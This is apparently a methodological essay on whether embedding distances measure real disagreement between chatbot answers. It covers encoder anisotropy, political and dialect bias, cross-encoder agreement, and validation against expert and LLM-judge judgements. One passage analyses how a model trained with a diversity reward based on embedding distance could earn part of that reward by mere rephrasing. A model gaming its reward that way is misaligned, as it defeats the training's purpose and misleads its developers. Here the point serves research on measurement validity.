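The check can't distinguish crowding from shared subject matter. All of these reasons discuss drugs and side effects, so their embeddings should be somewhat similar even with an encoder that has no crowding. Comparing them with texts from outside medicine would have helped. A low average doesn't prove that the embeddings are evenly spread, either. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) shows that training a model to lower its average random similarity shifts the mean of the embeddings without spreading them more evenly. If half the vectors pointed north and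 half pointed south, their average similarity would be about zero, although they would all lie on one line.

The team had whitening ready as a correction. Whitening subtracts the average vector, finds the independent directions in which the embeddings vary, and divides the values along each direction by their standard deviation. Every direction then has the same variance, so one that hardly varied before, and may be mostly noise, counts as much as the most informative one. When Ren and colleagues applied full whitening to five encoders, the average benchmark score of each fell, by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Removing only the average direction changed the scores by between −0.05 and +0.69 points. Heckmann and colleagues were therefore probably right not to use whitening, although their check doesn't establish that the embeddings were evenly spread.

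The starting level still affects their results. One of their metrics converts each similarity to a scale from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and halving, then multiplies it by the agreement on the numerical score. Unrelated reasons with a similarity of 0.30 to 0.40 would get 0.65 to 0.70. With an encoder whose similarities are as crowded as e5-small's, they would get about 0.87, so a model could earn most of the marks for its reasoning by giving reasons unrelated to the question.

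### When training leaves the cosine undetermined

A more basic objection is that the cosine similarity between two embeddings can depend on arbitrary details of how the model was trained. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this for a type of recommender system in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* The system gives every user and every film a vector, and predicts how much a user will like a film from the dot product of their vectors.

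Suppose two films have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has vector (2, 1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the first number in each film's vector by 3 and dividing the user's first number by 3 leaves the predictions unchanged but raises the cosine to 0.8. Dividing the films' original first numbers by 3 and multiplying the user's by 3 also leaves the predictions unchanged, but the cosine becomes −0.8. If training depends only on the predictions, it gives no basis for choosing among the three versions.

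The proof covers only linear models with a penalty on large numbers in the product of the user and film tables. With another common penalty, applied to each table separately, the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated users and items, and for deep networks they say only that they expect similar or larger problems. Some later papers overlook these limits. *GLARE* (2024), on legal search, cites the work as showing that differences in how a large language model was trained make text similarities arbitrary.

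*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem disappears if training forces every vector to have length 1, because rescaling one coordinate would then change the lengths. The proof has a gap, since stretching one coordinate while shrinking another can leave the lengths unchanged. For example, if the two films are scaled to length 1, their cosine can change from 0 to 0.5 while their lengths and the predictions stay the same. Adding a third film at (1, 0) rules this out, so the paper's conclusion should hold for a varied collection.

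The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Steck and colleagues had already proposed training on cosine similarity as a remedy, and Bouhsine accepts that scaling vectors to length 1 after training doesn't solve the problem. Most text encoders train with a contrastive loss based on cosines, so the freedom in the film example doesn't apply to them.

Even when training determines the cosine, the cosine can be a poor measure of disagreement. Bouhsine says that the scores of sentence encoders trained this way reflect genuine semantic relationships, but such encoders often place an opinion closer to its opposite than to a paraphrase. Word frequency can also affect the cosine. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports that the cosine between two uses of a word in the same sense falls by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubles. Switching to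 straight-line distance wouldn't help, because for vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance, so both give the same ranking.

### Political side and dialect

In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested whether encoders place a question closer to articles from the questioner's own political side. They used about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers leaning left and right. GPT-5 mini wrote 3,723 pairs of questions, each pair covering the same aspect of the same story from the two sides. For each question, they found the ten closest articles and subtracted the left-leaning share from the right-leaning share. The political gap is the result for the right-leaning question minus the result for the left-leaning one.

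They also tested dialect by using a program to rewrite 4,999 patients' questions to an online doctor with features of African American Language. For each question, each encoder ranked 112,165 answers and scored 1 if the doctor's original answer came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

| Encoder | Political gap | Average loss from dialect rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.050 |
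| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.051 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| BM25 (word matching, no encoder) | 0.043 | 0.024 |

All the gaps were statistically significant, but the political ones were small. They amount to a right-leaning article replacing a left-leaning one once in every four to nine searches. Some of this may be good retrieval. In one pair about the minimum wage, the left-leaning question is about whether a rise would reduce poverty and the right-leaning one is about lost jobs, so different articles would answer them better.

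Tang and colleagues also adjusted for how partisan each question's words were, and the gaps between paired questions mostly remained. On 2,552 real questions from Reddit, the encoders' gaps ranged from 0.024 to 0.062, but the gaps for BGE-large and Qwen3 were no longer significant after the adjustment. The team acknowledges that the program's dialect rewrites add some noise and probably exaggerate the effect of dialect. Questions that patients wrote themselves in the two dialects showed a larger gap for most encoders, but the two groups also asked about different conditions.

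In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found that Google's EmbeddingGemma was much less sensitive to dialect. Tweets in African American English had an average similarity of 0.92 to human rewrites in standard English, compared with 0.53 to 0.87 for translations into six languages and 0.41 for unrelated texts. The two findings are compatible. The average distance between a tweet and its rewrite was 0.08, only about a seventh of the distance between unrelated texts, but a small shift can move the right answer down a ranking of 112,165 medical answers.

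Two encoders with similar benchmark scores could also have opposite political leans. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, used the encoder GTE-base to find the closest document in a collection to each of 200 political questions, then had a language model classify those documents. The average was −0.43, on a scale from −1 for entirely liberal to 1 for entirely conservative. This figure reflects any lean in the collection as well as the encoder's. But light fine-tuning of the encoder reversed the lean with only a small loss of accuracy on a separate question-answering test.

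### Language and machine authorship

Language can have a much larger effect. In *Steering beyond Language*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 1,500 sentences across 18 languages, using embeddings taken directly from LLaMA-2-7B, a language model not trained as an encoder. In 36.2% of comparisons, a sentence was closer to an unrelated sentence in its own language than to its own translation.

How much multilingual training reduces the problem depends on the encoder. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) searched for the Italian or German counterpart of Swiss court summaries. Nomic-v2 ranked the right one first 60% of the time, while the multilingual encoder E5-large did so only 17.5% of the time. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) also reports that a Nomic encoder was the most balanced between languages and that a multilingual E5 encoder strongly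 favoured the language of the query.

Fan and colleagues then used LEACE, an algorithm that changes embeddings as little as possible while preventing a linear classifier from predicting a chosen label from them. Removing language this way raised E5-large's accuracy to 82.6%. Using LEACE to remove each chatbot's style, with the chatbot's name as the label, would also remove a consistent difference in policy, because the method gives every group the same average embedding. Fitting the correction on uncontroversial questions and then applying it to the sensitive ones would be safer, though it isn't known whether style carries over well enough between topics.

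Evidence suggests that encoders' bias toward machine-written text comes from their training. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) compared how highly encoders rank human texts and machine-written versions of them. On its relative scale, a negative score means the encoder favoured the machine text. The fully trained E5 encoder scored −22.7 and −29.4 on two collections. Encoders without supervised training had mixed preferences, and one, Contriever, scored +19.9 and +17.7. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examines the same explanation with 13 encoders and 14 collections, partly by fine-tuning unsupervised encoders on search data.

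This bias matters most when researchers compare chatbots with people, as in the study of Reddit answers. If all the texts come from language models, a general bias towards machine text affects them all. An encoder might still be biased towards the style of whichever model generated its training pairs, but these studies don't test that.

### How a bias can create an outlier

If one direction in an encoder's space represents political side and accounts for 1% of each answer's squared length, it adds 0.01 to the similarity of two answers that use the same side's vocabulary and subtracts 0.01 when they use opposite sides' vocabularies. If only the target model uses right-leaning terms, it will be 0.02 further from each peer than the peers are from one another, even if every answer reaches the same conclusion from the same facts. In the audit of DeepSeek and Meta, Claude stood out on US questions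 with a gap of about 0.006. A direction with 0.3% of the squared length could produce this gap. This is only a possible explanation, because Tang and colleagues didn't test INSTRUCTOR, the audit's main encoder.

A few answers in another language could have a similar effect. If a model answered 5 of 100 English questions in Chinese, and those answers were 0.50 from the peers' answers instead of 0.02, its average distance would rise by 0.024.

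Control questions detect a bias that affects every topic, but they wouldn't detect one tied to the vocabulary of the sensitive topic, such as the choice between "reunification" and "annexation" for Taiwan. An auditor could test for this by writing the same answer in each side's terms and measuring the distance between the two versions. Gaps between models' answers that are smaller than this distance could come from vocabulary alone.

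### What agreement among encoders shows

Repeating an analysis with several encoders is a useful check. The audit's conclusions held with all four encoders tested, so they are unlikely to result from a peculiarity of one encoder, such as its pooling method or the instruction it received. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the encoders measured the right thing, because they can share an error.

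Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues compared 19 encoders on five collections of documents in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024). They used centered kernel alignment, which compares the tables of similarities that two encoders assign to all pairs of texts. A score of 1 means the tables match except for scale. The scores ranged from about 0.61 to 0.99. Three encoders from different developers (bge-large, UAE-Large and mxbai-embed-large) scored 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so using all three would give a researcher little more evidence than using one.

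A standard formula shows how quickly the benefit shrinks. If each of n encoders has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging four encoders halves the typical error if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only about 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. That value is only an illustration, since the alignment scores aren't correlations between errors. The scores still give reason to choose encoders from distant families.

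Even very different encoders can fail in the same way. All five encoders in Tang and colleagues' study placed questions closer to articles that shared the questions' political leaning, and so did simple word matching. Many encoders also failed Blair and colleagues' test with opposite opinions. A method with different weaknesses, such as a count of refusals or an entailment model, would be a better check than another encoder.

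Similar encoders can also disagree about close cases. Caspari and colleagues found that the overlap between two encoders' search results varied most when only the top few results were compared, even where the encoders' overall alignment was high. Comparisons between chatbots often involve similarly small differences, because all the answers address the same question.

### Instructions and new versions

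When an encoder accepts instructions, the researcher also has to choose what instruction to give it. *PRISM* (2025) gave INSTRUCTOR and another encoder, InBedder, instructions written for political bias analysis. An instruction can change the scale of the distances as well as their emphasis. When Ren and colleagues told a multilingual E5 encoder to classify the text, the length of its average vector rose from 0.849 to 0.926. The average distance between random sentences, which is one minus the square of that length, fell from 0.28 to 0.14. A researcher who kept the same cut-off would therefore count far more pairs as similar.

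A researcher could also try ten instructions and report the one that makes a suspected model stand out. Auditors can prevent this by fixing the wording before they see any distances and also reporting the result with a neutral instruction. Asking for stance did little to help the encoders that Blair and colleagues tested, so the instruction isn't proof of what the encoder measures.

Changing to a new version of an encoder can shift the scale just as much. The average similarity of random sentences fell from 0.67 with bge-base-en to 0.35 with its successor, version 1.5. Both are openly available, so researchers can keep using the old one, but they may not have that option with a commercial encoder. Direct tests of how commercial updates affect distances are hard to find. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) come fairly close in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*. They changed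 the mix of topics in collections of text and measured how strongly six methods registered the change. Two OpenAI encoders, ada-001 and ada-002, did well, but neither was consistently more sensitive than the other.

Vectors from different versions of an encoder generally can't be compared directly, so an audit that runs for months should store the answers themselves. Researchers can then embed all of them again if the encoder changes. It also helps to keep a fixed set of paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated texts, and to measure the distances between them each time the audit runs. If those distances change, the encoder has changed, and a shift in the distances between chatbots' answers may not mean that the chatbots have changed.

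## Comparing distances with expert judgement

A fixed set of test texts can show that an encoder has changed, but not whether its distances were right in the first place. The most direct check is to ask experts which answers differ. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) asked teachers to compare comments on the same piece of pupils' work, some written by other teachers and some by language models. The comments averaged about 140 words, the length of a short chatbot answer.

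### Why choose the odd one out

Each expert saw three comments and picked the one whose ideas differed most, ignoring tone, length and style. For essays, this was the comment that asked the pupil to change something different, and for mathematics, it was the one that gave a different account of what the pupils were saying.

Nam and colleagues asked experts to pick the odd one out of three comments rather than rate similarity. They argue that people find similarity ratings difficult and use the scale differently, a problem that the law students who rated insurance clauses had. Picking the odd one out avoids this problem because a strict expert and a lenient one can still agree on the choice.

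The drawback of asking experts to pick the odd one out is that their choices show which comments are closer together, but not whether any two of them agree. Experts would pick an odd one out from three comments that nearly agree, just as they would from three that contradict one another.

### One triplet in numbers

An encoder gives a similarity for each pair of comments, so Nam and colleagues had to convert three similarities into three probabilities. They assumed that a comment is more likely to be the odd one out if the other two are similar to each other. For comments A, B and C:

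P(A is the odd one) = sim(B, C) / [sim(A, B) + sim(A, C) + sim(B, C)]

Suppose A asks for a clearer argument, while B and C both ask for more evidence. The encoder gives B and C a similarity of 0.90, and gives A a similarity of 0.80 with each of them. The probability for A is the similarity between B and C divided by the sum of all three similarities, which is 0.90/2.50, or 0.36. B and C get 0.32 each.

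The Hellinger distance then compares these probabilities, q, with the shares of experts who chose each comment, p:

H = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

The Hellinger distance is 0 when the two sets of numbers match and 1 when they have no overlap. If every expert chose A and the encoder assigns 0.36 to A, the encoder's distance from the experts is √(1 − √0.36), or 0.63.

| Prediction for A, B and C | Distance if every expert chose A |
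|---|---|
| Judge picks A every time (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Encoder favours A (0.36, 0.32, 0.32) | 0.63 |
| Uniform guess (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.65 |
| Encoder favours B (0.32, 0.36, 0.32) | 0.66 |
| Judge picks B every time (0, 1, 0) | 1 |

Nam and colleagues chose the Hellinger distance over the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite when a prediction gives zero probability to an option that even one expert chose. If 95% of experts choose A and 5% choose B, a prediction of A alone has a Hellinger distance of 0.16, and a uniform guess has 0.56. The uniform guess would score better under Kullback–Leibler divergence.

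The conversion can also give a poor score to an encoder that ranks the comments correctly. The encoder in the example scores barely better than guessing because its similarities are all high and their ratios are close to 1. With an encoder that places its embeddings close together, even a perfect ranking would score about 0.65.

### Scores on mathematics and essays

For the mathematics data, eleven teachers and two language models wrote notes on four classroom transcripts. Ten other mathematics educators then completed 640 odd-one-out tasks. For the essay data, 32 English teachers and four language models gave feedback on 18 essays, and seven English teachers completed 458 tasks.

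Nam and colleagues compared 36 measures with the experts' choices. They used word overlap (BLEU) and 16 encoders, with and without a correction that removes the main directions of variation. They also tried two topic models, which describe a text by how much of it falls under each topic, and LLM judges, which answered the odd-one-out question five times per triplet.

*IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same study, used a score that doesn't depend on the conversion. For each pair of comments, it calculated how often the experts picked neither in the triplets that contained both. It then ranked the pairs by this frequency and correlated that ranking with each measure's ranking. The table gives both scores. Lower is better for the distance and higher for the correlation.

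| Measure | Distance, mathematics | Distance, essays | Rank correlation, mathematics | Rank correlation, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.650 | 0.493 | – | – |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.650 | 0.449 | 0.360 | 0.373 |
| 16 encoders, uncorrected | 0.650 to 0.653 | 0.481 to 0.490 | −0.071 to 0.133 | 0.195 to 0.563 |
| Topic model (LDA) | 0.639 | 0.476 | 0.278 | 0.155 |
| Topic model (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 | 0.491 | 0.416 |
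| LLM judge (GPT-4.1) | 0.541 | 0.374 | 0.683 | 0.618 |

Judged by distance alone, the encoders are almost useless on both tasks, but their correlations with the experts' rankings differ between the tasks. On essays, most encoders rank the pairs moderately well, and 14 of the 16 do better than word overlap. On mathematics, their rankings have almost no relation to the experts' ranking. The encoders still correlate with one another on mathematics, which shows that they can agree without being valid.

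Nam and colleagues report that the LLM judge improved on the other methods by 11% for mathematics and 18% for essays. Some of this lead comes from the judge's output format. When they asked GPT-4.1 for a similarity score for each pair and converted the scores as they had for the encoders, its distance rose to 0.624 on mathematics and 0.452 on essays. BERTopic did slightly better than this on mathematics, as did word overlap on essays.

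The lead on essays also depends on how researchers process the embeddings. With a different correction, which keeps only the main directions of variation, the SimCSE encoder reached 0.415, so the judge's distance was only about 10% lower. But in the preprint, this kind of correction cut SimCSE's rank correlation from 0.472 to 0.130 at best, so it's unclear whether the correction helps.

The evidence for the judge's advantage is stronger on mathematics. Even when GPT-4.1 scored pairs directly, its rank correlation was 0.558, while no uncorrected encoder exceeded 0.133.

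### Difficulty, style and shared words

The experts also rated how hard each choice was. GPT-4.1 matched their majority choice on 70.6% of the easy mathematics triplets and 44.1% of the difficult ones (an appendix table gives 73.4% and 35.0%), where guessing would give 33%. We would expect this gap if the measure responds to the same differences as the experts, since a clear outlier should be easier for both to identify.

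The encoders didn't show this pattern. On mathematics, OpenAI's ada encoder had a distance of 0.65 for both easy and difficult triplets. On essays, it seemed to do better on the difficult triplets, with a distance of 0.46 compared with 0.51 on the easy ones. The scoring probably explains this, because experts are more likely to split on a difficult triplet, and a split vote is closer to the encoder's nearly equal probabilities.

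To test the effect of style, Nam and colleagues rewrote the two mathematics notes with the lowest average similarity more formally. Similarity rose by between 17% and 82% across five encoders, while GPT-4.1's score rose by 5% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 2%. This is weak evidence because it rests on one pair of notes. The pair was chosen for its low similarity, so a small rise would look large as a percentage. The rewriting also changed more than formality, since it gave both notes the same opening words and dropped a remark about exponents from one of them.

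The simpler problem with word overlap was that teachers paraphrase pupils instead of quoting them. The average BLEU score between a comment and its source was 0.0127 for essays and 0.0004 for mathematics. Nam and colleagues conclude that comments sharing so little text with their sources are bound to share little with each other. Word overlap still ranked the mathematics pairs better than any encoder did.

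*StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test of what misleads encoders. Twelve engineers read product ideas, such as a measuring cup for blind people, and decided which of two variants was more similar to each idea. Claude Opus 4.8 had written the variants to keep or change the core mechanism, the implementation or a supporting feature. In the 233 comparisons where most engineers chose the same variant, two widely used encoders matched the majority's choice 51% and 52% of the time, about the same as chance.

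Agreement varied widely around that average. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small agreed with the engineers 94% of the time when only one variant kept the core mechanism and both changed the implementation, but only 5% of the time when both kept the core mechanism and one also kept the supporting feature. An encoder that missed the difference would be right about half the time, so something must have biased this model towards the wrong answer. The cause may be wording, since a variant that keeps every part of an idea has to be reworded throughout, while one that changes a single part can keep the rest of the text.

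Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 break each idea into purposes, mechanisms and implementations, and compared the embeddings of those parts. These comparisons matched the engineers' judgements 87% of the time. The encoder was still text-embedding-3-small, so its embeddings could evidently capture many of the differences when a single vector didn't have to represent the whole idea.

### Sentence pairs and sets of answers

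Encoders do much better on sentence-similarity benchmarks, which are collections of sentence pairs rated by people. Tacheny's six encoders had rank correlations above 0.8 with such ratings. But the pairs can range from unrelated to nearly identical, so an encoder can get much of the ranking right just by detecting the topic. Answers to the same prompt share a topic, so an encoder has to distinguish them by finer differences.

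A standard formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose an encoder's scores have a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings. In a new set, the true similarities are only a third as spread out, and the encoder's errors are as large as before. The new correlation is

(0.85/3) / √(1 − 0.85² + (0.85/3)²) = 0.47

The encoder works as it did before, but its errors are now large compared with the differences it has to detect. A correlation of 0.47 is typical for the encoders on essay feedback. The narrower range can't easily explain the near-zero correlations on mathematics.

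Comments are also longer than benchmark sentences, which usually make one point each, and a comment of 140 words may make five. In *SEFORA*, Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026) divided feedback on college essays into single points before comparing them. Two graduate students rated the similarity of 120 pairs, and the best encoder's correlation with their average rating was about 0.67. That isn't directly comparable with the rank correlations in *IDEAlign*, but it suggests that encoders work better when each text makes a single point.

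Encoders can also distinguish different answers to the same prompt, at least when the answers are short and the contrast is strong. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) separated diversity of content from diversity of form. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as probably the first systematic evaluation of diversity measures for generated text.

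Tevet and Berant had crowdworkers write five answers to a prompt that differed as much as possible in content. The same workers then picked one of their answers and reworded it five times. For example, someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes might get five ways of saying "not much". Both sets vary in form, but only the first varies in content, so a good measure of content diversity should score it higher.

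| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Sentence completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rating the whole set | 95% | 81% | 89% |
| Sentence-BERT encoder | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Variety of words and phrases | 77% | 67% | 68% |

Each percentage is the best accuracy that a single cut-off on the score could achieve in distinguishing the two kinds of set, and guessing would give 50%. An encoder from 2019 came fairly close to the human raters. However, a set of five different answers and a set of five rewordings of one answer differ in content diversity about as much as two sets can. Two chatbots' answers are more likely to share four points and differ on a fifth.

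The ranking changed when Tevet and Berant varied a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. On replies to comments, word variety correlated with temperature at 0.89, while people's ratings and the encoder correlated at about 0.8. They infer that temperature mostly changes form. A researcher who tested diversity measures only by raising the temperature would therefore prefer word variety, the measure that was worst at detecting new content.

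### What people respond to

Human ratings also have confounds. In a pilot, Tevet and Berant found that raters gave low diversity scores to sets of poor-quality answers, however varied the answers were. Raters also had trouble judging more than ten answers at once.

The wording of the question put to raters also matters. Qiu and colleagues asked their raters to judge the overall similarity of each pair of answers before rating meaning and form separately. The overall ratings correlated at 0.714 with the meaning ratings when form was held constant, and at 0.326 with the form ratings when meaning was held constant. So people asked to rate "similarity" without guidance are partly rating layout and tone. Even against the meaning ratings alone, word overlap (a correlation of 0.538) did better than whole-answer embeddings.

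Choices may not always be better than ratings. Tevet and Berant also asked people which of two sets was more diverse, and this didn't clearly improve on rating each set. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues got usable ratings by developing a detailed guide with instructors and revising it until the raters' scores settled. The two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.757.

That figure also gives a standard for the automatic measures. If a third person were as reliable as the first two, and all three made independent errors, the third person's correlation with the average of the other two would be

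0.757 / √((1 + 0.757)/2) = 0.81

The best language model reached 0.813, so it did about as well as another rater would. The best encoder, at 0.67, didn't.

### When experts differ

Nam and colleagues don't report how often two experts made the same choice, so their study lacks this kind of standard. The scores for a uniform guess give some indication of how often the experts agreed, because a guess scores 0.650 when they are unanimous and less when they split. On mathematics, the guess averaged exactly 0.650 with no variation, so no triplet had a split vote. Several experts are unlikely to have agreed on every difficult triplet, so most likely only one expert judged each.

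The guess averaged 0.493 on essays, so the experts must have split on at least 24% of the triplets. That minimum assumes every split was a three-way tie. If every split was two against one, they split on about 75%.

With only one vote per triplet, even a perfect method can't get a distance of 0. Suppose 60% of all experts would choose A, 30% would choose B and 10% would choose C, and a method predicts exactly those shares. Its average distance from the choice of one randomly selected expert is

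0.6 × 0.475 + 0.3 × 0.673 + 0.1 × 0.827 = 0.57

GPT-4.1 averaged 0.541 on mathematics. Real triplets may be more clear-cut than this invented one, but without repeated votes nobody can tell how much of the 0.541 comes from the judge's error and how much from variation among experts.

The preprint offers a partial substitute for measuring agreement between experts. Nam and colleagues redrew the experts' choices at random 100 times, and the resulting rankings had average correlations of 0.906 on essays and 0.812 on mathematics. GPT-4.1's correlations were much lower, at 0.618 and 0.683. But the redrawn samples reuse the same experts' choices, so the correlations measure how stable the pooled ranking is rather than how well one expert's choices would predict another's. Measuring that would require comparing each expert's choices with the others' on the same triplets.

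Repeated votes would also help distinguish carelessness from real differences of opinion. If half the English teachers care most about structure and half about evidence, they will keep splitting on the same triplets however many of them vote. An average of their choices would represent neither group. A researcher could still test whether a distance matches each group's choices, but couldn't tell from the votes which group has the better idea of what matters in an essay. Participants' approval votes have the same limitation, since they depend on who takes part.

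None of these studies asked people whether both texts could be accepted together, the question that defines disagreement. On the scale that Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues used, a score of 0 covers both irrelevant and contradictory pairs. An encoder could therefore match those ratings perfectly and still not distinguish an answer that contradicts another from one that changes the subject.

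## Checking distances against LLM judges

Expert comparisons take a long time to collect, so researchers often check their distances against an LLM judge instead. Arbabi and Kerschbaum, for example, used judges in their audit to confirm what they had flagged using distances. A judge is a reasonable substitute for experts up to a point, since GPT-4.1 came closer to the teachers' choices in *IDEAlign* than the encoders did. Judges are also cheap enough to run on hundreds of pairs, and some of the results look very good.

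### Two favourable results

The highest agreement between embedding distances and LLM judges comes from *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), in which three copies of a model conversed for 1,000 rounds with no topic or task. The copies kept using new words, but the embeddings of their text stayed fairly close to where they had started, with the last 500 rounds at an average distance of only 0.192 from the first ten. The team calls this semantic collapse, a claim that holds only if the distance reflects what the conversations were about.

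To test this, Kong and colleagues divided 15 conversations, three for each of five models, into 1,500 stretches of ten rounds, which form about 1.12 million pairs. They sorted the pairs by distance into five groups of equal size and drew 40 at random from each. Two judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rated how similar in meaning the two stretches in each of the 200 pairs were, from 1 to 5, without seeing the distances.

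The rank correlation between distance and rated similarity was −0.861 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.717 for Claude Opus 5. It is negative because a larger distance should go with a lower rating. The correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol is as strong as the best one that Tacheny's encoders achieved with human ratings of sentence pairs. When the judges saw 20 of the pairs again in reverse order, they gave nearly the same ratings.

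In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on maths problems without giving them the answers. The training treated the most common answer to each problem as correct, and gave a larger reward to solutions whose embeddings lay further from the others. This was meant to stop the model from solving everything in the same way. If the encoder responded only to wording, the model could earn the extra reward just by rephrasing, so Zhou and colleagues had a practical reason to check their distances.

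The check used 60 competition problems with 64 solutions each. For each problem, it sampled from the most similar third and the least similar third of solution pairs, ranked by cosine similarity. DeepSeek-V3.2 then judged whether the two solutions in each pair used the same mathematical approach. The judge agreed with the cosine ranking on 83.9% of the pairs, labelling 77.2% of the similar pairs "same" and 90.6% of the dissimilar ones "different". Labelling every pair "different" would have matched the judge only 57% of the time. Agreement was highest, at 92.2%, for problems with the longest solutions, which is reassuring because a single vector can easily lose the details of a long text.

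Zhou and colleagues seem too generous in concluding that the encoder rarely treats different solutions as similar. The judge found different approaches in 22.8% of the pairs with the most similar embeddings, and these made up about a fifth of all the pairs it labeled different. A new approach written up in the usual way could therefore earn little extra reward.

They also had DeepSeek-V3.2 reword 300 solutions while keeping every step. The average distance between a solution and its rewording was 0.166, compared with 0.319 between separate solutions to the same problem. The first figure is about half of the second, though they describe it as a marginal change. A model could therefore get some, but not all, of the reward by rephrasing.

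Rewarding distance did help the model find correct answers. On one set of competition problems, its rate of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts was 43.2% with the reward and 27.0% without it. With an OpenAI encoder instead of the Qwen one, the rate was 39.7%. These results don't depend on a judge, because the problems have known answers. But they don't show that the encoder recognized mathematical approaches, since rewarding other kinds of variety might have helped too.

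### AI coders that disagreed in similar words

Labels provide a different kind of check because they record a decision. In *Disagreement as Data*, Tajik, Simon and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a DeepSeek-R1 model sort segments of maths tutoring sessions into eight categories, such as "encouragement" and "instruction". Each copy had a different assigned personality and wrote out its reasoning before choosing. Across 9,746 cases, the team found a correlation of 0.54 between the cosine similarity of the two copies' reasoning and whether their labels matched.

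| Labels | Reasoning | Pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Similar | 4,598 | 0.965 |
| Same | Divergent | 2,193 | 0.916 |
| Different | Similar | 275 | 0.954 |
| Different | Divergent | 2,680 | 0.863 |

Even when the coders disagreed about both the label and the reasons for it, the average similarity was 0.863. A threshold of 0.8 for "the same answer" would have counted the typical disagreement as agreement. Both coders discussed the same segment and the same eight categories, so their texts were bound to have a lot in common. The embeddings were also plain averages of BERT's token vectors, the method that did poorly in Reimers and Gurevych's tests.

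Tajik and colleagues don't give a rule for deciding when reasoning was divergent. If they used the similarity score itself, the gaps between the similar and divergent rows partly result from how the rows were sorted, and only the comparison by label is informative. For that comparison, the table implies average similarities of 0.949 for matching labels and 0.871 for different ones, but the text gives 0.957 and 0.904. If the text's figures are right and the scores follow bell curves, a random pair with matching labels would be more similar than a random pair with different labels about 80% of the time.

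That is useful for deciding which cases a person should read first. The similarity scores were also somewhat related to how difficult the categories were for humans. They clustered most tightly for greetings and encouragement, where human coders had agreed best in earlier work. But a reviewer who read only the low-similarity pairs would miss most of the 275 in the third row, where the coders reached different decisions in nearly the same words.

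Low similarity didn't always reflect a difference of opinion either. Sometimes one coder worked through every category while the other went straight to the one it chose, which is mainly a difference in format. The encoder also processed at most 512 tokens, so it could miss a decision at the end of a long piece of reasoning.

Coders could assign more than one label, so different labels didn't always mean they disagreed. For one tutor's remark, the first coder chose both "instruction" and "aligning to prior knowledge", while the second chose only "aligning to prior knowledge", which is closer to an omission than a disagreement.

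### How the choice of pairs raises agreement

These studies also chose their pairs differently, which accounts for some of the difference in their results. Tajik and colleagues used every pair they had, and the two texts in a pair always concerned the same segment. Zhou and colleagues left out the middle third of each problem's pairs, where similarities are neither high nor low and mistakes are most likely. Suppose that the cosine ranking did no better than chance on those pairs, matching the judge half the time. Agreement over all the pairs would then be

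(77.2% + 50% + 90.6%) / 3 = 72.6%

The true figure is probably between this and 83.9%. A study that uses only the extremes can show that a measure separates clear cases, but not how it performs on an ordinary pair.

Mixing topics can have a larger effect. In this invented example, a judge rates nine pairs of texts from 1 to 9 by how different the two texts in each pair are.

| Texts in the pair | Cosine distances | Judge's ratings | Rank correlation |
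|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the same question | 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 | 3, 1, 2 | −0.5 |
| Answers to related questions | 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 | 6, 4, 5 | −0.5 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 | 9, 7, 8 | −0.5 |
| All nine pairs | | | 0.85 |

Within each row, the distance ranks the pairs mostly in the opposite order to the judge, even though the two correlate highly over all nine pairs. The high overall correlation comes entirely from the differences between rows, which anyone could detect from the topics alone. Statisticians call this problem range restriction, and it may also help explain why encoders do better on sentence-pair benchmarks than on teachers' feedback. Comparisons between two chatbots' answers to the same prompt always belong in the first row.

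Kong and colleagues avoided sampling only extremes. They drew 40 pairs from each of five equal-sized groups, so their sample represents the whole collection fairly. But only 74,250 of the collection's 1.12 million pairs, or 6.6%, come from within one conversation, so we would expect about 13 such pairs among the 200 sampled. About 80% of all the pairs combine conversations by two different models.

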